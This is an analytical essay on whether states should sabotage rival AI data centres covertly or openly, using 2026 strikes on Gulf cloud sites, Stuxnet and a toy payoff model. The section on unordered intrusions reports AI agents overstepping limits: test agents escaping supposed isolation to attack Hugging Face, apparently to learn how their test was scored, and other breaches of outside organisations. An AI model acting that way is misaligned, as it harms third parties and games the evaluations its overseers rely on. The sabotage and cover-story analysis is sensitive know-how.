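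An exchange of attacks on data centres would favour whichever side had more of them. Suppose B has ten large clusters and A has four. If each destroys two of the other's, B has eight left and A has two, so B goes from having two and a half times as many clusters as A to four times as many. The state most alarmed by a rival's progress is usually the one behind, which would lose a larger share of its clusters in an even exchange. It might still attack if the project it feared depended on a single cluster. If A admitted its attack, an exchange would be more likely, because B's citizens would see an obvious way to reply in kind.

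B could also announce in advance that it will retaliate for hacking. In the wargame run by Booth and Reddie, threats deterred planned cyberattacks about as often as conventional ones, but players made threats against cyberattacks far less often. They seemed to accept hacking as inevitable. If real governments behave like this, A may risk less by sabotaging B covertly than it would if B made the threat.

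### The data centres that Iran struck

The first known cases of a state deliberately bombing commercial data centres occurred in the war that began in February 2026. Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning.

Iran claimed the Bahrain attack. Its Fars news agency said the aim was to identify how data centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work, as Kahn reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). AWS declined to comment on that claim. It said drones had "directly struck" the two UAE sites but that the damage in Bahrain came from a strike nearby, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Iran may therefore have claimed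 a near miss as a deliberate hit. An admission is usually good evidence of who attacked but weaker evidence of the intended target, especially if the attacker wants the credit.

Iran made further claims in the following months.

| When | What Iran claimed | What the owner said | What the host state said |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 March** | A deliberate attack on Amazon's site in Bahrain | Direct hits in the UAE, damage from a nearby strike in Bahrain | Bahrain and its neighbours took Iran's attacks as a whole to the UN |
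| **Early April** | Strikes on Amazon in Bahrain and Oracle in Dubai | An unnamed source told the *Financial Times* of damage in Bahrain | Bahrain blamed Iran for a fire at a company's site but did not name the company |
| **July** | Cruise missiles destroyed Amazon's site in Bahrain | No immediate comment | No immediate comment |

The April attacks followed a public threat on 31 March, when Iran's Revolutionary Guards, the military force that answers to its supreme leader, named 18 American technology firms as targets and accused them of helping to kill Iranians (bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026)). Bahrain's interior ministry then reported a fire caused by "Iranian aggression", in a post quoted by Virgin Radio Dubai's *Fire breaks out at company facility in Bahrain after Iranian attack* (2026). The ministry didn't name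 the company that was hit, perhaps to avoid alarming other investors. In 2007 Syria similarly named Israel as its attacker but hid what Israel had destroyed.

The Guards called the July attack on Amazon's data center in Bahrain a reply to American air strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, according to AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain*, which added that nobody had independently verified the claim. Amazon's Bahrain region was already out of service, and Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (2026) judged that the strike made no difference to customers because the company had moved them elsewhere. So Iran could announce a matching reply while doing little new harm. Days later the Guards claimed to have destroyed the site's remaining building (RIA Novosti's *В Иране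 заявили, что уничтожили здание дата-центра Amazon в Бахрейне* (2026)), which suggests that their earlier claim was exaggerated.

The main diplomatic response came on 11 March, when the UN Security Council demanded that Iran stop attacking the Gulf states and Jordan. The vote was 13 to none, with two abstentions, and the text did not mention American or Israeli strikes on Iran (ARY News' *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* (2026)). The resolution covered all of Iran's attacks and deplored the targeting of civilian objects. No government seems to have announced a military reply specifically to the data centre strikes. In July, Washington justified its own strikes by citing attacks on a merchant ship and on American troops in Jordan. This fits the view that deaths provoke states more than damaged machines do, although it's hard to tell during a war which attack prompted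 which reply.

Iran reacted more strongly to an attack on its own side. In March, according to w.media's *Bank data center targeted in Iran* (2026), a strike on Tehran hit a data centre of Bank Sepah, which reportedly pays Iran's soldiers. Foreign minister Abbas Araghchi, apparently speaking of the same attack, said the enemy had bombed a bank branch "full of employees" and promised retribution (Oman Observer's *Iran signals it will hit US, Israeli economic and tech targets*). A government that wants to respond to an attack on computers can still point to the people who worked beside them.

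Iran also threatened an AI site to deter attacks on its own infrastructure. On 3 April, according to Small Wars Journal, a Guards general published satellite images of the Stargate campus that OpenAI is building in Abu Dhabi and threatened to strike it if Trump carried out his threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants. This had nothing to do with what the computers might produce. Israel bombed Osirak because of the plutonium it could make, but a state might attack a cluster just because its owner values it. If A hit B's cluster during a quarrel over trade or Taiwan and said nothing, B might not know whether A objected to its AI work at all.

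These attacks show that data centres are easy to damage, but are a poor guide to a crisis between the United States and China, because a weaker state hit ordinary cloud services in third countries during an open war and admitted it.

### Outages and ruined runs

The Gulf attacks also show how quickly the public notices when data centers are hit. AWS divides each region into separate zones so that customers can survive the loss of one. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the March strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE, and several large banks, two payment firms and the ride-hailing company Careem reported disruption. The sites were still offline in September (Hindustan Times, *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, 2026). Some customers lost their data for good (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left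 customer data beyond recovery*, 2026).

If an attack disabled a cluster that also served customers, B's citizens would know within hours that something was wrong, whereas nobody in Tehran lost access to a bank account when centrifuges broke at Natanz. B's leaders would have to explain the outage, and they could blame a software fault for a while, but not if the attack had left a crater. A corrupted training run would be much easier to hide because it can pass for an ordinary fault. A's choice of target and weapon therefore partly determines how much it can hide by staying silent.

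A may not know what it is hitting, though. In *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, two researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, consider it very unlikely that Iran knew whether the data centres it hit were doing military work. Cloud companies do not publish lists of their clients or say where they run each client's work, and they can move that work between sites. International inspectors could count the fuel at Osirak, but no inspectorate checks what runs on a cluster, and the same chips can train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next.

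This makes admitting a strike riskier. If A announced that it had destroyed a military AI project and B then showed that the building had mostly handled hospital records, other governments would probably believe B. Israel had a milder version of this problem in 1981, when critics disputed its account of Osirak. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections partly so that states can spare data centres that only run consumer services. They also advise building large data centres far from cities, which would reduce deaths from a strike but not prevent outages.

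A could limit the damage by striking only the cooling equipment, which usually stands outside the halls where people and chips are. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the *Financial Times* that "if you knock out some of the chillers", a data centre can go fully offline. But B could presumably replace the chillers much faster than the chips, so A would gain less time.

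### How long a hidden campaign can take

Stuxnet may have damaged centrifuges for as long as two and a half years before anyone identified it. A shouldn't count on having that long against an AI project. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the length of task AI systems can complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, that length would grow about 140-fold over two and a half years, and about 2.7-fold over the six months that Israel took to find and bomb al-Kibar. The institute doesn't sell AI, but evidence of fast progress helps justify its budget. The ability to complete longer tasks also doesn't translate directly into military power, and the trend may not last.

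In September 2026 the American developer Anthropic published a more dramatic figure, saying that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic sells Claude, and it used its own models to rate the work. Its chief executive was calling that month for the industry to slow down, so the company had both commercial and political reasons to present progress as fast. The figure still shows why a rival government might feel short of time.

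Hidden sabotage is deliberately slow. At Stuxnet's pace of roughly one attack every 27 days, A would have about three chances to spoil a three-month training run. A faster campaign would do more damage but look less like bad luck.

The deadline for an attack also differs. A working data centre holds nothing that would spread fallout, so A can wait longer than Israel said it could at Osirak. But once B has trained a model and copied it to another site, wrecking the original cluster does not take the model away. A therefore has to act before B makes the copy, and it may not be able to see when that happens. Construction is slower and easier to see, so an attack on unfinished buildings or their power supply might delay B longer than an attack on the software, but it would be much harder to pass off as a fault.

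### Intrusions that no government ordered

Few governments had both the motive and the skill to build Stuxnet, which narrowed the list of suspects. An attack on an AI project could also come from an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on computers without step-by-step instructions. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems while the laboratories that made them were training or testing them.

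In the largest known case, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. In a separate investigation, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them.

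Anthropic admitted the same month that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In June, a laboratory's agents also entered an Australian government portal without permission, and the public learned of it only in September.

Suppose AI agents from a laboratory in A break into a ministry in B. B's investigators trace the traffic to servers rented by a company that also has military contracts, and see hundreds of intruders working together. A well-funded intelligence operation would look much the same. A's government might know nothing about the break-in, since even OpenAI took a week to recognise its own agents' work. If so, its denial would be honest, but B could not easily tell it from a false one.

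The same incidents give A an excuse. Its spies could hack B's cluster and, if caught, blame a runaway experiment. This is a better cover story than blaming a criminal gang because such accidents have happened. It also lets A apologise without admitting that it tried to coerce anyone, much as Washington apologised after bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. B's leaders might gladly accept the story if they wanted to avoid a fight.

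However, if B accepts the excuse and blames a careless company, it learns nothing about how far A's leaders would go. It may instead conclude that A can't control its own AI, which is one of the fears that states are expected to act on under MAIM. An invented accident could therefore give B a reason to sabotage A's laboratories.

Records could help separate a real accident from a faked one. METR reconstructed much of what OpenAI's agents did and why. A could offer B, or investigators both sides trust, similar access to a laboratory's logs. That would expose commercial secrets, and perhaps A's hacking methods, so A might refuse even if it were innocent.

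### The US–China incident channel

A government whose laboratory has lost control of its agents would want to warn its rival before the rival drew its own conclusions. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel they could use for this. The White House said on 25 September that the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", would hold its next exchange by November, and would set up a communication channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council said the next day that they had agreed to establish a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for "AI incidents". Both statements appear in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

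The difference in names matters little because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that Xi had agreed to use it too, although the Chinese text did not use it. More importantly, neither passage defined an incident, so it is unclear whether a failed training run that B suspects A of causing would count.

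Progress since then has been slow. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech that the dialogue had begun, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said the two countries were still establishing the channel, and that he expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in China that month. Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government seems to have announced by late November that the channel was working.

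Governments can share only what they know, even through a working channel. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and that bills to require such reports have stalled in Congress. The accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September does not require them to notify regulators either. China's government has more power over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company in July, Washington could not have sent a useful warning until OpenAI understood what had happened and chose to report it.

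A might also use the channel to admit privately to sabotage and tell B what it objected to and where it would stop. But A could just as easily use the channel to pass off sabotage as an accident. If B found out, it would have good reason to ignore A's next warning, even if that warning was true.

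## Comparing the options in a crisis over AI

Suppose State A and State B have an incident channel but can't agree about B's training cluster, and A's leaders are considering attacking it. B would learn more from an acknowledged attack, but a covert one would probably carry less risk of retaliation. A small model with invented numbers can show which beliefs the choice depends on, but not what A should do.

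### A model with invented numbers

Disabling the cluster is worth 60 to A, and deterring B from reviving the project is worth another 100. If B retaliates seriously, A loses L. Doing nothing is worth 0.

| | Chance that B is deterred | Chance of serious retaliation | A's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hidden strike** | 0.2 | 0.05 | 60 + 20 − 0.05L = 80 − 0.05L |
| **Admitted strike** | 0.5 | 0.15 | 60 + 50 − 0.15L = 110 − 0.15L |

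Admitting the strike gains A an extra 30 from deterrence but adds 0.1L to its expected losses, where L is the loss from serious retaliation. The two options are therefore equal when L is 300. The hidden strike scores higher when L is above 300 (55 against 35 if L is 500), and the admitted strike scores higher when L is below 300 (72.5 against 67.5 if L is 250).

The value of disabling the cluster doesn't affect the comparison, because both strikes disable it. With these chances, the two options break even when L is three times what A gains by deterring a revival. If B could rebuild within months and A therefore valued deterrence at 200, admitting the strike would be better as long as L was below 600.

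The result also depends on the belief that admitting an attack makes retaliation more likely. The tanker experiments support that belief, at least where the evidence leaves some doubt. But in another survey experiment, by Pischedda and Cheon, Americans' support for air strikes or war did not differ significantly between cases where Russia claimed responsibility for an explosion at a NATO base and cases where it denied it. If A's leaders thought a covert strike and an acknowledged one both carried a 5% risk, they should admit the attack whatever the value of L.

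One hidden strike may not be enough, though. Suppose B's cluster recovers from each attack and A needs four to disable it. If each strike has a 5% chance of provoking serious retaliation, the chance that at least one of the four does so is 19%.

| Hidden strikes needed | Chance of serious retaliation | Score when L is 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 55 |
| 2 | 10% | 31 |
| 3 | 14% | 9 |
| 4 | 19% | −13 |

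At L = 500, the admitted strike's score of 35 is already better than that of two hidden strikes. Four hidden strikes carry more risk than one admitted strike and deter less, so they are worse at any L. This comparison slightly favors the admitted strike because it assumes that strike succeeds at the first attempt. That may be reasonable if A bombs the building, but if A hacks the cluster and then admits it, the cluster will recover as quickly as if A had said nothing.

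### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is the difference between a likely small reply and an unlikely large one. A 50% chance of losing 50 and a 5% chance of losing 500 both give A an expected loss of 25, but a government can survive many losses of 50 and may not survive a single loss of 500.

Hidden force might provoke small replies more often than admitted force. Sukin and Hedgecock's cadets were more inclined to escalate after a deniable attack, although they preferred milder responses. Suppose a small reply lowers A's score by 40 and follows 60% of hidden strikes and 30% of admitted ones. At L = 500, the score then falls to 31 for hidden force and 23 for admitted force, so hidden force's lead shrinks from 20 to 8. The break-even L rises from 300 to 420. If small replies also led to further attacks, the lead could disappear.

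The risk of nuclear war is harder to score. If a nuclear war counted as a loss of 100,000 for A, a one-in-1,000 chance that an admitted strike would lead to one would lower the strike's score by 100. A one-in-10,000 chance would lower it by only 10. Nobody can tell from past crises which probability is closer to the truth, yet the 90-point gap between the resulting scores is larger than any other difference in the model.

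The model also treats B's response as a fixed probability, though much of it depends on what B knows. The 0.2 chance that a hidden strike deters B might be the product of a 50% chance that B works out who attacked it and a 40% chance that it then gives up. A could try to raise the chance that B identifies it without publicly acknowledging the strike.

### Telling B in private

A state that uses force can decide separately whether to keep an attack secret beforehand and whether to claim it afterwards. Poznansky and Perkoski (2016), in *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace*, argue that a cyberattack usually has to be secret until it happens, but that claiming it afterwards is a political choice. An attacker can claim an attack publicly or tell only the victim, for instance by leaving a signature in the code. They later called this voluntary attribution (Poznansky and Perkoski 2018).

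Whether claiming an attack is useful depends on what the attacker wants. A spy gains nothing from announcing a successful theft, since the victim will close the way in. In UConn Today's *Claiming Credit for Cyberattacks* (2018), Perkoski similarly argued that Russia had little to gain by claiming its alleged interference in the 2016 American election, because it wanted to influence events rather than attract attention. If A only wants B's chips to fail, it may have no reason to claim the attack, but if it wants B to stop building, a claim helps by showing that A can do the same again.

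Privately admitting responsibility to B after a silent strike would convey that message while letting B's leaders pretend not to know who was responsible. They could then give in without their public demanding retaliation. But as Poznansky and Perkoski point out, bystanders don't learn what A can do, so A would have to send separate messages to any other state it wanted to deter.

The model gives a rough test of when such a message is worth sending. At L = 500, each extra percentage point of risk lowers A's expected payoff by 5, and five extra points of deterrence raise it by the same amount. A message that raised the chance of deterrence from 20% to 35% would therefore be worth sending if it raised the risk of serious retaliation by less than three points.

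B might work out who attacked it without any message. Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024), in *Can you have it both ways*, argue that unclaimed attacks anger their victims, and that anger makes people feel certain and want someone to blame. Other countries stay calmer and so remain in doubt. In 2019, for example, Washington blamed Iran for attacks on tankers in the Gulf of Oman, while Japan and Germany thought the evidence insufficient.

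In one survey experiment, some respondents were told that their own country had suffered a major terrorist attack, and others that a different country had. Both groups saw the same evidence, which pointed to a fictional armed group that hadn't claimed responsibility. People in the target country were substantially more likely to name a culprit with confidence, partly because they were angrier. If this applied to covert force in a crisis over AI, the target could understand the attacker's message while other countries remained unsure who was responsible, and that doubt would still protect the attacker.

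But a victim can be confident about who attacked it and still be wrong. If a third state had also threatened the cluster, B's leaders might blame that state and attack it. A private message would prevent this mistake. It's unclear how far the experiment applies to a failed training run, since terrorist attacks kill people and B's engineers might not suspect an attack.

A could also send its warning before the attack, like the private threats in Kurizaki's model. But a more precise warning would make the attack easier for B to defeat. A could say that it will stop any run above a certain size without saying which flaw in B's network it plans to use. Even a vague warning would encourage B to copy its model to another site.

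Private messages could reach B through officials or directly from A's president. Katagiri and Min think that talks that begin near the top are less likely to stay private and more likely to turn into posturing. The private contacts of June 2025 probably helped Washington and Tehran stop, but they accompanied an acknowledged attack, so they don't show whether a private message could replace a public one.

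An attacker can sometimes make a demand without revealing its identity. Hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace broke into Sony's servers and demanded that the company not release *The Interview*, a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. North Korea, the main suspect, denied involvement. According to Poznansky and Perkoski, the threat partly succeeded because Sony knew that the hackers had its emails and financial records. A could likewise steal B's model, send back part of it as proof, and threaten to publish the rest unless B stopped. But publishing the model would give the world the technology that A was trying to contain.

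### A public doctrine with unadmitted attacks

A could announce in advance which AI projects it will sabotage and then refuse to discuss any particular failure. MAIM, as Hendrycks and colleagues describe it, comes close to this.

The announcement includes the demand and the limits that a silent attack would leave out. Refusing to comment afterwards would be normal, as *#SorryNotSorry* finds that states accused of cyber operations typically neither confirm nor deny them. This helps them keep a crisis stable while leaving open the possibility that they were involved. A could answer every accusation by repeating its doctrine.

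However, the doctrine weakens A's deniability before A has done anything. If a cluster failed, other governments and B's citizens would find A's silence less convincing. B could also publicly accuse A. *Public Secrets* notes that both attackers and defenders have begun to acknowledge cyber operations publicly, and that each can choose among several degrees of publicity.

The doctrine also binds A less than it seems to. A's voters can punish a president for breaking a public promise only if they can tell that he broke it. If B's cluster kept running, voters would not know whether A had tried and failed, was still trying, or had never tried. B's leaders would not know either, unless A told them privately.

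### Admitting the attack later

A could stay silent at first and admit the attack later, as Israel did with Syria. It might admit it if B rebuilds or once B is less able to retaliate. A could also leak its role without formally admitting it. Poznansky and Perkoski note that current and former American officials anonymously acknowledged responsibility for Stuxnet.

While A waits, somebody else may claim the attack. Poznansky and Perkoski expect political hacking groups to claim attacks more readily than states do, because such groups need to prove what they can do and have less reason to fear reprisals. More than one terrorist group sometimes claims the same attack. If a hacking group claimed responsibility for B's failed training run, then to be believed A might have to reveal how it had broken in, and B could then fix the flaw.

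A late admission may also embarrass B's leaders. If they knew about the attack but told their public that a cooling system had failed, the admission would expose their lie. They could then face demands to retaliate months after they had decided to let the matter drop. Suppose the admission made B 10 points more likely to abandon the project. At L = 500, it would be worth making only if it added less than two points to the risk of serious retaliation.

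### Open pressure as a cover story

A government can also openly pressure its rival while secretly attacking it. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis, 2026) argues that a government may do so even when it expects the open pressure to achieve nothing. If A publicly demanded that B stop and B's cluster then failed for no visible reason, people would suspect A even without direct evidence. A public measure such as a trade embargo would give them another explanation.

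In the model, an audience such as voters, legislators or allied governments wants to punish leaders who use secret methods it dislikes. The audience sees any public measure and the outcome, but only sometimes learns of a secret act. Leaders don't act secretly when exposure is very likely. When it is unlikely, some combine an effective secret act with a costly and ineffective public one. This works only if the audience isn't sure whether the public measure is effective, because otherwise it would realize the measure was a cover.

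Suppose A's allies think there is a 30% chance that A is sabotaging B's cluster. They expect B's training run to fail 10% of the time by accident and 70% of the time with sabotage. If the run fails, they should put the chance of sabotage at 75%. Now suppose A has also blocked chip sales to B, and the allies think this alone would make the run fail 40% of the time. If the run fails, they should then put the chance of sabotage at only 47%.

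Open pressure can raise suspicion before anything happens, because it shows how much A cares. If the chip ban raised the allies' initial estimate from 30% to 40%, their estimate after the failure would be 58%. That is still lower than 75%, so the ban would benefit A after a success even though it drew attention to A beforehand.

Joseph and Malis's main case is Guatemala in 1954, where the CIA secretly trained 480 Guatemalans to overthrow President Jacobo Arbenz while the Eisenhower administration publicly denounced his government and, after he bought Czechoslovak weapons, imposed a naval blockade. Frank Wisner, a senior CIA official, warned that a strong circumstantial case against the United States could be as damaging as documentary proof. Arbenz fell in June. Two years later, an American historian reviewing the evidence gave Washington's open diplomacy much of the credit for his fall and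 found it hard to show that American officials had helped plot the invasion.

An alternative explanation is that Eisenhower used every tool that might help. Joseph and Malis answer that some of the public steps hurt, because American outrage over the weapons rallied Guatemalans behind their government. Their argument is plausible, but Wisner argued against delaying the operation to allow more open measures, so even the official most worried about suspicion had other priorities.

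A would need a public measure that could explain the damage. A chip ban could explain missing spare parts or a delayed expansion, but not corrupted training data. If the cover story also convinced B's leaders, they would learn from the ban what A wanted, but nothing about A's willingness to attack. The tactic would also be harder to use repeatedly. Joseph and Malis think that governments that keep using covert action will arouse suspicion even if they are never caught, so the fourth attack on B's cluster would probably be riskier than the first.

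Public threats can help to hide a concession as well as an attack. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's tough stance and his pledge not to invade Cuba helped to explain the Soviet withdrawal, which helped to conceal his promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. A could publicly threaten the cluster while privately offering B something, such as access to advanced chips, in return for stopping. B's leaders would have to accept looking as if they had backed down.

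### The conditions for each choice

Covert force makes most sense when serious retaliation would be disastrous, one or two attacks would be enough, and B's leaders can learn who was responsible without their public finding out. The target's failure must also go unnoticed by outsiders, which rules out a cluster that runs a country's payment systems.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI could improve surveillance enough to make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. If AI projects also became highly resistant to cyberattack, deterrence would depend on threats of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. A state that relied on hidden force would then have to choose between an open attack and giving up, perhaps when it most feared its rival.

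The case for admitted force is strongest when B would otherwise rebuild quickly, because deterring a revival is then worth more than delaying one project. A needs a line that it can state and monitor, an explicit promise to strike again if B crosses it, and the forces to keep that promise. It also needs to be right about what it hit, since B will invite journalists to the site. The strike should kill nobody if possible. A controls most of these conditions but not the size of L. Between two nuclear powers L is likely to be very large, so admitted force is a better choice against a weaker state than in a crisis between the United States and China.

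A may do better by threatening B than by striking, whether openly or covertly. The model scores inaction at 0, but a threat that worked would be worth 160, because B would stop the project and not revive it. At L = 500, a threat with a 22% chance of success is worth as much as an admitted strike, and one with a 34% chance is worth as much as a single hidden strike. This assumes that B doesn't retaliate for a threat and that A does nothing if it fails. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes states policing their own projects under the threat of sabotage, but adds that this would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it.

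Restraint also looks better when A is unsure what the cluster is for. If the project has only a 50% chance of being dangerous, and stopping a harmless one is worth nothing, the benefits of both strikes halve while the risks stay the same. At L = 500, the hidden strike's score falls to 15 and the admitted strike's to −20. Inspections or better intelligence could then be worth more to A than either attack.

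If A threatens B and waits, however, B can use the delay to move its chips or copy its model, so a later attack would achieve less. A public threat would also be a promise that A's president had to keep or break. To choose restraint, he would have to be fairly confident that B's project couldn't succeed before the two governments finished talking.
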